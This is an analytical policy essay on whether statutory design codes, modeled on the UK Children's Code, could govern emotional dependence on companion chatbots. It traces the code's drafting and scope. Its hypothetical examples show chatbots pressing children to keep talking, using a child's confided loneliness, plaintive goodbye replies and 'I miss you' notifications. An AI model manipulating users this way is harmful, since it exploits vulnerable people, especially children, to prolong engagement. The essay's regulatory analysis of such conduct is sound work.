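# Whether Statutory Design Codes Can Govern Emotional Dependence on Conversational AI

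## Design codes, companion chatbots and emotional dependence

A statutory design code is a set of design standards that an Act of Parliament requires a regulator to write and to take into account when enforcing the related law. The model case is the UK children's code, formally the Age Appropriate Design Code, which sets out how online services such as apps, games and websites should handle the personal data of users under 18. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote it under section 123 of the Data Protection Act 2018. The code took effect on 2 September 2020, and the ICO has expected services to meet it since 2 September 2021.

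Companies now sell chatbots as friends, partners and confidants, and people also confide in chatbots sold for other purposes. In the United States, state legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). Most of those laws deal with harm to users' emotions and relationships, including dependence on the chatbot. A country could write such rules as a design code, and the children's code provides several years of experience with that method.

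### What kind of rule a code is

A code explains existing legal duties and, unlike a statute, creates no new ones. The ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2022), the published text of the children's code, describes the code as "not a new law". The binding duties behind it come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the general law on the use of personal data.

Suppose a game shares a child's location by default. Under one of the code's standards, services should leave location tracking off by default. The ICO cannot fine the company for departing from that standard, but it can investigate whether the company used the child's data fairly and lawfully, as the GDPR requires. Section 127 of the 2018 Act then obliges the ICO to take the code into account, and courts must do the same wherever a provision of the code is relevant. The company can still defend its design, and the standard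 allows a different default if the service can demonstrate a compelling reason. But the ICO warns that a company that doesn't follow the code will probably find it harder to prove that it complied with the law. If the ICO finds a breach of the GDPR, its powers range from warnings and reprimands to fines, which for serious breaches can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

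The ICO therefore uses *conform* for the code and *comply* for the law, and only a failure to comply with the law can lead to a fine.

Ordinary guidance is weaker. A regulator can publish it without an Act requiring it, and no statute obliges courts to consider it. The ICO has published such guidance to accompany the code, for example on methods of checking age and on when children are "likely" to use a service. The ICO's *Background to the Children's Code* explains that the name "Children's code" covers the whole collection, but the section 127 duty applies only to the code itself. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act is a statute, despite the word "Code" in its name.

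An industry's voluntary code has no Act behind it. In June 2026 the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published a recommended practice for general-purpose AI that emulates empathy to build a relationship with the user. The chair of the group that wrote it argues in Tech Policy Press' *Intimate functionality* that the document spares regulators from starting from scratch. That may be true, but a company can ignore a recommended practice without breaking any law. JCOTS judged that social media companies' voluntary commitments had been largely ineffective against harm. A statutory code can give such commitments some force, however. The children's code bars uses of children's data that go against industry codes of practice, and it requires services to follow their own published rules.

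### The 15 standards

In brief, the children's code asks a service to do the following:

1. Best interests of the child: make these a primary consideration in design.
2. Data protection impact assessments (DPIAs): assess in writing the risks that its use of data creates for children, and reduce them.
3. Age appropriate application: establish users' ages with a certainty that fits the risk, or give everyone a child's protections.
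4. Transparency: explain its use of data in language that suits the child's age.
5. Detrimental use of data: avoid uses of children's data that others have shown to harm wellbeing, or that conflict with industry codes, other regulation or government advice.
6. Policies and community standards: keep to its own published rules.
7. Default settings: start with high privacy, absent a compelling reason.
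8. Data minimization: collect and keep only what the features a child knowingly uses require.
9. Data sharing: disclose no child's data without a compelling reason.
10. Geolocation: leave tracking off by default, and show the child when it is on.
11. Parental controls: show the child when a parent is monitoring.
12. Profiling: leave it off by default, and protect children from its harmful effects.
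13. Nudge techniques: refrain from steering children into giving up unnecessary data or privacy protections.
14. Connected toys and devices: include tools that make conformance possible.
15. Online tools: give children prominent ways to use their data rights and report concerns.

The code is mostly about privacy, but standards 1, 2, 5, 6, 12 and 13 also bear on wellbeing. A child's best interests, the subject of standard 1, include health, and the data protection impact assessment in standard 2 can record a risk to it. Standard 5 mentions wellbeing explicitly, and standard 12 specifically mentions content detrimental to a child's health or wellbeing. Standard 6 is relevant when a company promises a safe service but doesn't provide one. The headline wording of standard 13, which seems the natural place for a rule against manipulation, covers only data and privacy. Elizabeth Denham, the Commissioner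 who issued the code, complained in its foreword of techniques that persuade young people to spend more time on a service. None of the 15 headline standards forbids those techniques by name, a gap that dates from the drafting.

### Companion chatbots, and assistants that people use as companions

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI that a company designs, or a person uses, for a continuing social or emotional relationship. Replika and Character.AI are examples that companies have marketed for social purposes. The JCOTS glossary limits the term to products whose makers design and market them for emotional support or social interaction, but JCOTS concludes that the line between such products and other chatbots that people use for company is "not meaningful from a policy standpoint".

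Its reasoning is that the risks come from the underlying technology and from particular design features, both of which a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini can share. The technology is the large language model, software that developers train on vast amounts of text to produce language. The features include sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily), details that make the software seem human, techniques that prolong conversations, and weak provision for ending them.

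An assistant can become a companion without anyone deciding that it should. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), from the Irish online-safety education group Children of the Digital Age, describes a hypothetical pupil who finishes a math problem with a chatbot and then, in the same chat, asks why a friend has stopped speaking to them. The Bennett School at the University of Cambridge (2025) attributes the comfort people find in AI companions to constant availability, emotional mimicry and perfect recall, and warns that the same traits make dependence more likely.

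A code that covers only products sold as companions would miss a homework assistant that a user also confides in. Covering every chatbot that can hold an emotional conversation would include nearly all of them and make companies answerable for a use that some never advertised. The wider scope still seems the better starting point, because confiding in an assistant carries much the same risks however it is advertised.

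### How many people use chatbots for company

On 24 November 2026 Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, published survey results under the headline *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Press reports give the exact figure as 81% within the previous six months, but differ on whom it covers. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* applies it to children aged 11 to 17. Children of the Digital Age applies it to internet users aged 8 to 17, and gives the sample as 2,004 children of those ages, surveyed with their parents in August and September. A Bengali news report from the Bangladeshi outlet bdnews24.com (2026) also gives the age range as 8 to 17.

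Among the children who used chatbots, 35% used them daily and 53% used them for schoolwork. About 9% of users aged 8 to 17 used one for company or to have someone to talk to. bdnews24.com reports that just over a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had tried roleplay with a chatbot, and that 12% of the 2,081 adults surveyed had chatted with AI characters.

A minority of children use AI for company, though the size of that minority depends heavily on the question asked. In May 2026, Ofcom (2026) reported that 11% of all 8 to 17 year olds had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". If both November percentages describe the same age group, 9% of the 81% is about 7% of children online. The lower figure is not evidence of a fall, since the two surveys asked different questions. The *Me Myself AI Report* (2025), from the UK online-safety nonprofit Internet Matters, found that 23% of child users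 sought advice from chatbots and 35% said that a chat felt like talking to a friend. Among vulnerable children, 50% said it felt that way.

Survey results for adults vary as much. JCOTS cites a Pew survey in which 14% of American adults used chatbots for companionship or emotional support, and a report by the UK's AI Security Institute in which about a third of respondents had used them for emotional support within a year.

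### What counts as emotional dependence

A user is emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they rely on it for emotional support, they find that reliance hard to reduce, and the reliance harms their wellbeing or human relationships. All three conditions must hold, so this definition is much narrower than most survey measures.

Emotional dependence is different from frequent use, attachment and trust. Some children who open a chatbot every day are doing their homework. Attachment is a feeling of closeness, and a person can be fond of a chatbot but go a week without it and be fine. *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a survey of people aged 18 to 24 by the Autonomy Institute, a British think tank, found that two in five had used an AI companion for emotional advice or therapeutic support, but only one in four trusted theirs "completely" or "quite a bit". Some people evidently seek comfort from a system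 they don't much trust, while others may trust a chatbot with their taxes without feeling any attachment to it.

A code that confuses emotional dependence with heavy use, or with enjoying a chatbot's warmth, will restrict the wrong people. A daily time limit would interrupt a student revising for an exam but would not affect someone who spends twenty minutes with a chatbot every night instead of calling a friend. A ban on warmth would deprive many users of a harmless pleasure to protect a few.

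Dependence is also distinct from engagement-prolonging behavior, which is anything a service does to extend a session or bring the user back beyond what the user came for. Dependence is a condition of the user, whereas an outsider can observe what the service does without knowing anything about the user's state of mind. Engagement-prolonging behavior may contribute to dependence, but a person can become dependent on a chatbot that does nothing to prolong use.

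None of the survey figures above measures how many users are dependent. The closest is probably Internet Matters' finding that 12% of child users talk to chatbots because they have no one else to speak to. Those children may be at particular risk, but they may also be getting some help they would otherwise lack, and the figure doesn't show which. JCOTS reports growing evidence that chatbot use correlates with emotional harm, but little evidence so far that particular design features cause that harm across the population. Researchers have begun running experiments to test whether they do.

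### Naming the conduct, checking for it and acting on the result

To judge whether a code can govern dependence, we can ask three questions with testable answers. Can the code describe the conduct precisely enough for a company to know what to change? Can an outsider check whether a particular chatbot engages in it? Can a regulator act on the result under a duty that the law imposes?

Location tracking is easy to govern with a design code because the code names a setting, an auditor can check it by opening an account as a child, and the GDPR supplies the duty. Chatbots are harder at each step. As JCOTS points out, even developers do not know in advance how a chatbot will answer, so one good reply proves little about the next. The harm may also build up over weeks of unobjectionable replies. Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions, considers risks that go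 beyond single harmful messages, and Children of the Digital Age concludes from it that safety testing should cover extended conversations. It is also unclear how far a law about personal data covers what a chatbot says to a lonely person.

Whether a design code can govern emotional dependence depends largely on how it frames its rules. A *behavior rule* forbids or requires a specific act by the chatbot. For example, it might forbid the chatbot from guilt-tripping a user who says goodbye. A tester can say goodbye several hundred times, in different words and moods, and count the replies that break the rule. But a company can get around the rule by having the chatbot respond to the goodbye with a tantalizing question instead.

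An *outcome rule* forbids designs likely to produce a particular result, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Such a rule would cover the tantalizing question and tricks that nobody has yet invented. But somebody has to show that dependence was likely, which takes evidence about people over time. The companies hold most of that evidence, and JCOTS found a lack of independent safety testing and incident reporting for commercial chatbots.

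A *process rule* requires the provider to assess, record, monitor or report a risk. For example, a provider might have to assess before launch whether its chatbot could foster dependence, and then report signs of it every year. A regulator can check compliance by asking for the documents, but a company can write an excellent assessment without changing the chatbot. The records could still supply some of the evidence needed to apply an outcome rule.

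The children's code mixes these approaches. Its geolocation standard resembles a behavior rule because it prescribes a specific setting, and its DPIA standard is a process rule. Standard 5 comes closest to an outcome rule, but it covers only uses of children's personal data that have already been shown to be detrimental or that conflict with an industry code, another regulation or government advice.

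## How the children's code was drafted, and what happened to its rule on prolonged use

The children's code began as an argument about the age at which children can consent to the use of their data. Where an online service relies on a child's own consent, the GDPR sets the minimum age at 16 but lets each country lower it to 13. The UK government chose 13 in its Data Protection Bill. On 6 November 2017 Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns for children's rights online, moved an amendment that would have let a service use the lower age only if it met minimum standards of age-appropriate design set by the Information Commissioner (Hansard, *Data Protection Bill*, 2017). A service that fell short would have needed a parent's consent for users under 16.

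Five weeks later she moved a different version, this time with the government's support. The amendment in Hansard's *Monday 11th December 2017* (2017) still had the Commissioner set design standards, now in a code, but it no longer tied them to the age of consent. A service that ignored the standards would therefore face no automatic consequence. The ICO's *Consultation on Age appropriate design* (2020) quotes the minister, Lord Ashton of Hyde, who instead assured peers that an organization that ignored the code would be "taking a significant legal risk".

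### Section 123 and the call for evidence

The provision became section 123 of the Data Protection Act 2018. It defines age-appropriate design as design that makes services "appropriate for use by, and meet the development needs of, children". It defines the standards as those the Commissioner considers desirable, having regard to children's best interests. Neither definition limits the standards to privacy. But the section covers only services that process personal data under the GDPR, and the ICO can punish only breaches of data protection law. Because Parliament let the Commissioner set standards on more than it could enforce, a dispute about wellbeing was likely.

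Before writing or amending the code, the Commissioner must consult the Secretary of State and anyone else she considers appropriate, including children, parents, people who represent children's interests, child development experts and trade associations. The companies that the code would constrain therefore had a statutory role in its drafting, through their trade associations.

Before the ICO began drafting the code, the government also gave it a list of 11 topics to consider. One was "the strategies used to encourage extended user engagement", according to the *Explanatory memorandum to the Age Appropriate Design Code 2020* (2020) from DCMS, the department then responsible for digital policy.

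The ICO asked the public about the same topics in a call for evidence that ran from June to December 2018 and drew 97 responses. For each topic, including extended engagement, it asked what design standards might be appropriate, how strict they should be for each age group, and which existing services showed good practice. The 5Rights Foundation, Baroness Kidron's charity, reproduced the questions in its response. The ICO also commissioned research into what children and parents thought of the government's list.

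### The draft of April 2019

On 15 April 2019 the ICO published a draft with 16 standards. The final code has 15 because the last one, on governance, is no longer numbered separately. Draft Standard 12 barred services from using nudge techniques to get children to hand over unnecessary data, turn off privacy protections, or "extend use". A nudge technique is a design feature that steers users towards the choice the designer prefers, such as a large green "yes" button beside a small "no".

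The draft's headline covered every nudge that prolonged use, whatever happened to the child's data, but the text beneath it was less consistent. One passage treated reward loops that keep users online as contrary to the GDPR's requirement of fairness, without mentioning data collection. Reward loops, of which the draft gave likes and streaks as examples, reward activity and so prompt more of it. But the instruction to services barred them only where they kept children engaged in order to "facilitate and maximise your collection of personal data". A game that used streaks to sell more virtual coins, without collecting further data about its players, would have broken the headline rule but arguably not the instruction.

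The draft addressed prolonged use in two other places. Draft Standard 4, on detrimental uses of data, had a subsection on "sticky" features such as continuous scrolling, notifications and autoplay. Services were not to use children's personal data to support these features until the government took a formal position on their effects. Draft Standard 11, on profiling, listed timed notifications that respond to inactivity among the things that may harm children's health or wellbeing.

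### The objection that wellbeing lies outside data protection law

The consultation closed on 31 May. The ICO counted more than 450 written responses, while DCMS gives the figure as 446. Most respondents supported the code's aims, and many endorsed its references to health and wellbeing. Criticism came mainly from online services and their trade associations.

Some respondents found the draft vague and wanted a fuller explanation of "detrimental", "nudge technique" and "sticky" features. Others objected that it restricted activities without evidence that they caused harm, and that a company could hardly work out for itself how a feature affects a child's development. Critics of the nudge standard said that likes were important to children's confidence and freedom of expression, and warned that companies would lose revenue if they could no longer prompt people to complete abandoned purchases.

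The objection that changed the text was that the draft exceeded the ICO's remit. Some respondents argued that the ICO was going beyond the Data Protection Act by considering wellbeing, and that the code should restrict nudges only where they affected privacy or the collection of personal data. Others thought the draft had similarly stretched data protection impact assessments to cover self-esteem and peer pressure.

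In its published reply, the ICO maintained that the code as a whole fell within its remit and had a sufficient basis in the GDPR, but it gave way on nudges. It amended the nudge standard to make clear that it was "concerned with nudges related to the use of personal data". It said it had moved the material on extending engagement to the standard on detrimental use, where it would address only strategies that relied on personal data. It also limited the impact assessment standard to risks arising from the processing of a child's data.

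The critics had a point about enforcement, because departing from the code was never punishable in itself. Deleting "extend use" therefore removed less legal force than the change in wording suggests. But the ICO could have defended a wider rule on fairness grounds, as it did for Standard 6. That standard covers a service's own published rules, even rules on bullying that have nothing to do with data. The ICO argued that a company collects a child's data unfairly if the child joined because of promises the company then breaks. The ICO's impact assessment for the code, *Age Appropriate Design Code* (2020), records that the Commissioner considered limiting Standard 6 to terms about personal data and decided against it. The draft code had contained a comparable argument about prolonged use, that a child who stays longer gives the service more data, but the ICO dropped it from the nudge standard.

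### The two versions compared

The final wording comes from the ICO's *13. Nudge techniques*, *5. Detrimental use of data* and *12. Profiling*. Most of the standards changed number between the drafts.

| Subject | Draft, April 2019 | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Headline rule on nudges | No nudging children to give unnecessary data, turn off privacy protections "or extend use" (Standard 12) | No nudging children to give unnecessary data or turn off privacy protections (Standard 13) |
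| Sticky features that use children's data | None, until the government takes a formal position (Standard 4) | Features that make it difficult to disengage are "likely to breach" the fairness principle (Standard 5) |
| When to take precautions | When evidence is "contradictory or inconclusive" and the government has no formal position (Standard 4) | When someone has "formally recommended" precaution although the evidence is disputed (Standard 5) |
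| Pause buttons, under the nudge standard | Services "should provide" such tools for all ages | Services "may also wish to consider" them |
| Timed notifications that respond to inactivity | Listed as possibly detrimental (Standard 11) | Listed as possibly detrimental, in the same words (Standard 12) |

The ICO's statement that it "moved" the engagement material is only partly accurate. When it removed the subject from the nudge standard, it did move a phrase about exploiting children's susceptibility to reward into Standard 5, on detrimental use. But the draft of Standard 5 already had its own subsection on extending engagement, with a stricter rule than the final one.

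The rule also lost status, because "extend use" had been in a headline standard and the final code covers prolonged use only in its explanatory text. In response to complaints that the code was too rigid, the ICO announced that it would assess conformance against the headline standards and that the remaining text was explanation and guidance for those who needed it. The passages on prolonged use therefore count only as illustrations of a broader standard on detrimental data use or profiling.

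The surviving text of Standard 5 is still fairly specific. It permits rewards, notifications and likes that don't rely on personal data, or that are designed so children can easily stop without feeling pressured or disadvantaged. Services should avoid offering a child personalized advantages in a game for playing longer, and avoid autoplay driven by the child's data. They should use neutral wording when offering the option to continue, without suggesting that a child who leaves will lose out. They should also introduce pause buttons that save a player's progress, or give children suitable information about taking breaks. The recommendations on neutral wording and pausing do not mention personal data, although the standard they illustrate does. The recommendation on neutral wording most resembles a rule about how a chatbot should respond when a user says goodbye.

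The line on timed notifications probably survived because nobody could say that it was outside data protection law. Profiling is by definition a use of personal data, and a service has to monitor a child's activity to know when the child has become inactive. The ICO's summary of responses on profiling mentions complaints about advertising revenue and worse personalization but none about notifications. The line isn't a ban, however. A service that profiles children must have suitable measures to protect them from the harms on the list, and if it can't, it should not do that kind of profiling.

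### Borrowing the Chief Medical Officers' advice

The ICO had a further difficulty with any rule about wellbeing. In its reply to the consultation, it said it was "not an expert" on what is detrimental to children's health. It therefore wrote Standard 5 to rely on outside expertise. The explanatory text names sources to consult, including advertising rules and the broadcasting code.

For its rule on prolonged use, the ICO relied on a commentary by the UK's Chief Medical Officers, the senior doctors who advise the country's governments. The commentary was on a survey of research reviews about screen-based activities and young people's mental health. The officers called for more research and recommended that, in the meantime, technology companies "recognise a precautionary approach in developing structures and remove addictive capabilities".

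The ICO turned this advice into a legal expectation through the GDPR's requirement that companies process personal data fairly. The GDPR's preamble adds that children merit specific protection. Using a child's data in a way that harms their wellbeing, or that goes against official advice on children's welfare, is unfair. The Chief Medical Officers advise companies to remove addictive capabilities, so a company that uses children's data to make its service hard to leave is likely to breach the fairness principle, even though no one has proved that the feature is harmful.

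The last step was a bold one. According to the ICO's impact assessment, the Commissioner considered not endorsing the advice at all, because the evidence of harm from engagement strategies was disputed. She adopted it despite the dispute because it came from professionals charged with protecting children's health.

This arrangement spares a data protection regulator from having to settle a medical dispute, and it lets the standard become stricter or looser as official advice changes, without a new code. But the standard is only as precise as the advice it relies on. "Addictive capabilities" could mean autoplay, a daily reward or a very good story, and the phrase was not drafted as a rule that a company could be fined for breaking. The ICO had to supply the detail itself, though it had said it was not an expert in this field.

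The code is also slightly ambiguous about how much authority the advice has. According to Standard 5, the government has no formal position on engagement strategies, but Standard 12 cites the Chief Medical Officers as an official government source. In Standard 5, the ICO narrowed the draft's instruction to take precautions wherever evidence is inconclusive, but it kept the broader instruction in Standard 12. A company could therefore read the code as requiring either of two levels of proof.

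### Parliament, the transition and the cost estimate

The ICO submitted the final text to the Secretary of State on 22 November 2019, within the 18 months the Act allowed. The government then had to notify the European Commission, which triggered a standstill until 23 April 2020. Neither the Commission nor any member state commented. The government laid the code before Parliament on 10 June under a procedure that brings a code into force unless either House votes against it within 40 sitting days. Parliament could reject the code but could not restore the words "extend use".

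Respondents had called the proposed three-month transition far too short, so the ICO allowed 12 months, the maximum under section 123. As a result, almost three years and nine months passed between Baroness Kidron's second amendment and the date by which the ICO expected services to conform.

The ICO's impact assessment came on 3 July 2020, when the code was already before Parliament. DCMS had earlier considered an economic assessment unnecessary because the code explained existing law, but the Secretary of State later asked for one. The ICO estimated that the code would affect about 290,000 businesses and that reading and absorbing it would cost them £60 million.

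Both figures are rough. The ICO had no count of online services that children were likely to use, so it borrowed the government's estimate that fewer than 5% of the UK's 5.9 million businesses would fall under the planned online harms law. That law had a different scope, and the ICO acknowledged it couldn't tell whether the borrowed number was too high or too low. To estimate the cost, it assumed that a manager in each business would read all 34,402 words of the code at 75 words a minute. That would take 7.64 hours and cost about £206 per business at £26.91 an hour.

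The £60 million covers only the cost of reading the code. The ICO could not estimate what companies would spend on redesign or legal advice, how much advertising revenue they would lose, or whether small firms would suffer more than large ones. It also did not quantify the benefits, such as less harm to children and greater trust in online services. Its conclusion that the benefits outweighed the costs was therefore a judgment, though it may well be right.

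The assessment covers prolonged use in even less detail. Under Standard 5, it lists the costs of finding relevant codes of practice and building systems to tag content, but does not mention the revenue a service would lose if children spent less time on it. That loss could be the rule's largest cost to a company that earns money from attention, and it would matter even more to one that sells companionship.

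### What a drafter of dependence rules would face

Anyone drafting a code on emotional dependence should expect the same complaints, and vagueness would be a greater problem than it was in 2019. Respondents found "sticky features" unclear even though the draft named several that were visible on screen, whereas a designer can't find dependence by inspecting a chatbot. The clearest parts of Standard 5 are its behavior rules, such as the one on neutrally presenting the option to continue. A drafter could state the outcome to be avoided and then list behaviors of that kind, but should give the list the same status as the headline, or companies may treat it as optional.

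Such a list would also need regular revision, because companies change their chatbots far more often than the children's code is updated. Every amendment to the code requires consultation and a return to Parliament, and in mid-2026 the legal news site Mondaq reported that the ICO had yet to update it. Putting the examples in separate guidance would make them easier to update, but courts and the regulator would no longer have a statutory duty to take them into account.

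The evidence would be open to the same attack as before. Companies would surely cite JCOTS's finding that the evidence against particular chatbot features is thin. A regulator could again rely on medical advice, but only if a recognized body recommended precautions specific to chatbots and concrete enough for designers to follow. Precaution would also have a drawback, because users value some of the suspected features, such as warmth and a memory for personal details, much as respondents in 2019 valued likes.

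Remit seems the hardest of the three problems, because better drafting cannot solve it. If a companion chatbot mentions a child's recent bereavement to keep the child talking, it is using personal data, so a rule like Standard 5 could apply. A stock plea of "don't go yet" may use no personal data, yet could have the same effect. A new statutory code on AI, which regulations passed in May 2026 require the ICO to write, would face the same limit because it also rests on the Data Protection Act. Parliament could avoid the problem by creating an underlying duty that covers emotional harm directly, but that wouldn't guarantee a rule on prolonged use. California's legislators were not confined to data protection, and they still dropped a provision on engagement rewards from SB 243, their law on companion chatbots.

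## What the children's code requires of a chatbot

If a chatbot company, like any other company, departs from the children's code, the departure matters only as evidence that it has broken some other rule and is not punishable in itself. Section 127 of the Data Protection Act, in *Part 5 The Information Commissioner* (2018), gives courts a broader duty to consider the code than it gives the ICO. The ICO must take relevant provisions into account when it carries out its functions under data protection law and the related regulations on electronic communications, while a court must do so in "any proceedings". If parents sued a chatbot company for negligence, a judge who thought the code relevant might therefore have to consider it, even though the claim had nothing to do with data protection.

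If the ICO investigated a chatbot that pleads with children to stay, the relevant standard would probably be Standard 5, on detrimental use of data, and any penalty would be for breaching the fairness principle in Article 5(1)(a) of the GDPR. The ICO describes the standards as cumulative, so excellent privacy settings would not excuse a failure on detrimental use. Even if the ICO finds against a company, it is more likely to allow time for changes when the company has documented its reasons for the design.

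### Which chatbots are in scope

The code applies to online services "likely to be accessed by children", even if the company does not aim them at children. It covers nearly all commercial services, including free ones funded by advertising, and it can apply to an American company that offers its chatbot to people in the UK.

The ICO interprets "likely" as "more probable than not". Taken literally, that test is very easy to meet, since any assistant with a million British users almost certainly has a child among them. The number of children therefore matters too. Under the ICO's *'Likely to be accessed' by children*, a service not aimed at children is covered if a "significant number" of them use it, meaning a material number. Commenting on the draft guidance, the law firm Macfarlanes noted in *Likely to be accessed by children* that "significant" need not mean many. The ICO's *Likely to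 be accessed guidance* records that the regulator considered setting numerical thresholds but preferred a list of factors. These include how many children use the service and how easily they can access it.

A popular general assistant is clearly in scope. Given the share of UK children in Ofcom's survey who use AI chatbots, the company behind it would struggle to argue that children are unlikely to use it. But a company that sells an assistant to tax lawyers could reasonably conclude that children are unlikely to use it, and the ICO would expect the company to write down its reasons. If evidence later showed that a significant number of children were using the assistant, the company would have to conform to the code or tighten access.

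It is harder to tell whether the code covers an adults-only companion app. Under the code, providers of services unsuitable for children should focus on keeping children out, "in which case this code does not apply". Some companies might have read this as a general exemption for adult services. In September 2022 the ICO clarified that adult services are in scope if children are likely to use them (ICO, 2023). Asking users to state their age is unlikely to be enough to show that children are absent, according to the law firm Wiggin's *The ICO publishes final guidance on likely to be accessed by children*.

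*Information Commissioner's response to 'Growing up in the online world'*, the ICO's 2026 submission to a government consultation, takes the position that a service with a minimum age in its terms has no lawful basis for processing the data of anyone younger. On that view, a company whose terms require users to be 18 breaks the law if 15-year-olds get into its app, even if the chatbot never pressures them to keep talking. The cheapest remedy is a better age check, which would protect the 15-year-olds but give the company no reason to reduce such pressure on adults.

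The code also excludes "preventive or counselling services" under section 123. The ICO takes this to mean sites and apps that specifically offer children counselling, health screening or similar services, so general wellbeing apps remain covered. A companion chatbot that is merely advertised as good for your mood is therefore in scope, while a chatbot that offers children counselling might be exempt from the code, though not from the GDPR. This looks odd because children seem at least as likely to become emotionally dependent on the counselling chatbot.

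### How Standard 5 applies to a plea to stay

The explanatory text of Standard 5 of the ICO's code, *Detrimental use of data*, exempts engagement features that do not rely on personal data or that a child can easily leave. The ICO would therefore have to show that a chatbot's feature uses the child's data and is hard for the child to leave. It would not have to prove that the child became dependent, because the standard borrows the Chief Medical Officers' precautionary advice. The ICO has a reasonable case for applying that advice to chatbots, since the officers addressed it to technology companies without singling out any type of service. A chatbot company might point out that the officers were writing about screen-based activities in general, before companion chatbots were common.

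More specific advice on Standard 5 would help. The ICO's *Common uses of children's data in online services* (2021) lists relevant outside codes and guidance on games, advertising, broadcasting, gambling and other subjects. The list dates from May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released, but it includes "loss of time" among the harms to children. This means excessive engagement caused by personalization, for example through reward loops and notifications. If the ICO accepted the IEEE's 2026 recommended practice on empathetic AI as an industry code, any provisions in it about children's data could also count under Standard 5.

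Consider three messages that a companion chatbot might send to a 14-year-old.

In the simplest case, the app displays a fixed plea, "Don't go yet!", whenever any user says goodbye, regardless of age or mood. Standard 5 probably does not cover this, because the feature does not rely on the child's data. The plea hardly meets the recommendation that the option to continue be presented neutrally, but that recommendation is only explanatory text under a standard about the use of data.

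Standard 5 applies most clearly when a chatbot has stored a child's remark about feeling lonely at night and responds to the child's goodbye with "Who will you talk to when you can't sleep?" The company is using something the child confided to make leaving harder. The standard would apply equally if the system had inferred the loneliness from late-night use, because the code also covers inferred data. The ICO could add Standard 12, on profiling, if the system automatically evaluates the child's mood or habits. It could also ask under Standard 8, on data minimization, whether the company needed to keep the remark at all. The company might be able to justify keeping it to make the chatbot a better listener, but not to pressure the child to stay.

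The last message is a notification reading "I miss you!", which the app sends when the child has been inactive for two days. The words are as generic as the fixed plea, but the timing depends on a record of what this child did. That brings the message within Standard 5, which counts notifications among the strategies for extending use, and Standard 12, which lists notifications timed to inactivity as possibly detrimental. A breach of the fairness principle is less certain here than with the loneliness message. One reminder that a child can dismiss doesn't make it difficult to disengage, but a series of increasingly plaintive ones might. If the app sent "I miss you!" to every user at six o'clock, the message's position under the code would be much the same as the fixed plea's.

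These results don't correspond very well to harm. The fixed plea may upset a child more than the notification does, but only the notification clearly falls under the standard.

### The argument that every conversation uses personal data

Critics of the fixed plea could reply that a chatbot can't respond to a goodbye without processing it, and that a conversation stored under a child's account is personal data. On this view, every message from a chatbot relies on personal data, so the exception for features that don't is irrelevant.

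The reply is correct about jurisdiction. The GDPR applies to the conversation, so the ICO can ask whether the company handles it fairly. But the reply's argument about Standard 5 is too broad. Most online games also keep an account for every child, and the ICO still distinguishes rewards that rely on personal data from rewards that don't. If an account alone counted as relying on personal data, hardly any feature could qualify for the exception. It is more sensible to ask whether the child's data shapes the feature that makes leaving difficult.

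The software usually shows whether a scripted message depends on what a child has said. This is harder to determine from the software for a language model, which produces each reply from the conversation so far and any memories the company supplies. A child who spent ten minutes describing a quarrel might say goodbye and get the reply, "But you haven't told me whether she apologized!" No programmer wrote that line, and the model needed no long-term memory to produce it, but it plainly depends on what the child said.

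A tester could investigate this by sending the same goodbye after different chat histories, repeating each test many times because the replies vary. If a lonely child gets more pleas than a contented one, or more pointed ones, the chatbot is using the child's data to prolong the conversation. If it pleads equally with everyone, its pleas resemble the fixed message, even though a model composed them. Standard 5 would therefore cover most personalized pleas, but it might not cover pleas made equally to everyone.

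The ICO would have two further arguments against the indiscriminate chatbot. First, the company may have chosen its plea because tests on children's accounts showed that it lengthened sessions, and Standard 5 applies to the use of children's data to "support" such features. A company that used only anonymous totals would have a better defense. Second, the ICO could bypass Standard 5 and argue directly from the GDPR that it is unfair to invite a child's confidences on a service designed to be hard to leave. Section 127 does not prevent that argument, but the company would quote the ICO's reply to the consultation on the draft code, in which the ICO said the standard would address only engagement strategies that relied on personal data.

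### A company's own promises

Standard 6 requires a service to follow its own published rules, so it can apply to the fixed plea if the company has promised not to use one.

Suppose a companion app's safety page assures parents that the chatbot will never discourage a child from ending a conversation. A tester says goodbye and the app displays "Don't go yet!" The company has broken its promise, and nobody needs to show that the message used the child's data or that the child became dependent. The fairness argument that the ICO used to keep Standard 6 broad connects the broken promise to data protection.

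The promise has to be specific. "We care about your wellbeing" would be almost impossible to enforce, and enforcing a promise to "avoid fostering dependence" would again require proving an outcome, with all the difficulties that involves. It is also unclear which documents count. The standard's examples are privacy policies, age restrictions, behavior rules and content policies, and on a social network the behavior rules apply to users. A chatbot company might argue that a document about how its model should behave is a statement of aims rather than a policy. That argument would be weak if the company had shown parents the same document as a reason to trust the product.

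Age limits show how effective a published promise can be. In its 2026 response, the ICO treats enforcing a minimum age as part of upholding published terms, and it has fined Reddit and the owner of Imgur for failing to keep out children under 13. But most promises about emotional harm will be vaguer than a numerical age limit.

Companies might respond by promising less, which seems to me a serious weakness. A company that publishes ten detailed commitments has far more ways to fail than a less scrupulous competitor with a one-line policy.

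A company can avoid Standard 6 by making no commitments, although parents and schools may prefer a service that makes specific ones, and Standard 5 applies either way. But Standard 5 doesn't cover the fixed plea, so a company that uses one and makes no commitments about it is bound by neither standard. A new code could close that gap by requiring every provider to publish a policy on how its chatbot responds when a user wants to leave.

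### What the 2025 Act added

Since the ICO wrote the code, Parliament has put part of what the code covers into binding law. Section 81 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in force since 5 February 2026, amended Article 25 of the UK GDPR, which requires companies to build data protection into their services. A company whose online service children are likely to use must now take into account "how children can best be protected and supported when using the services". It must also consider that children may be less aware of the risks of data processing and that their needs change as they develop. The Act calls these the "children's higher protection matters". They don't apply to preventive or counselling services, so a counselling chatbot is exempt here, as it is under the code.

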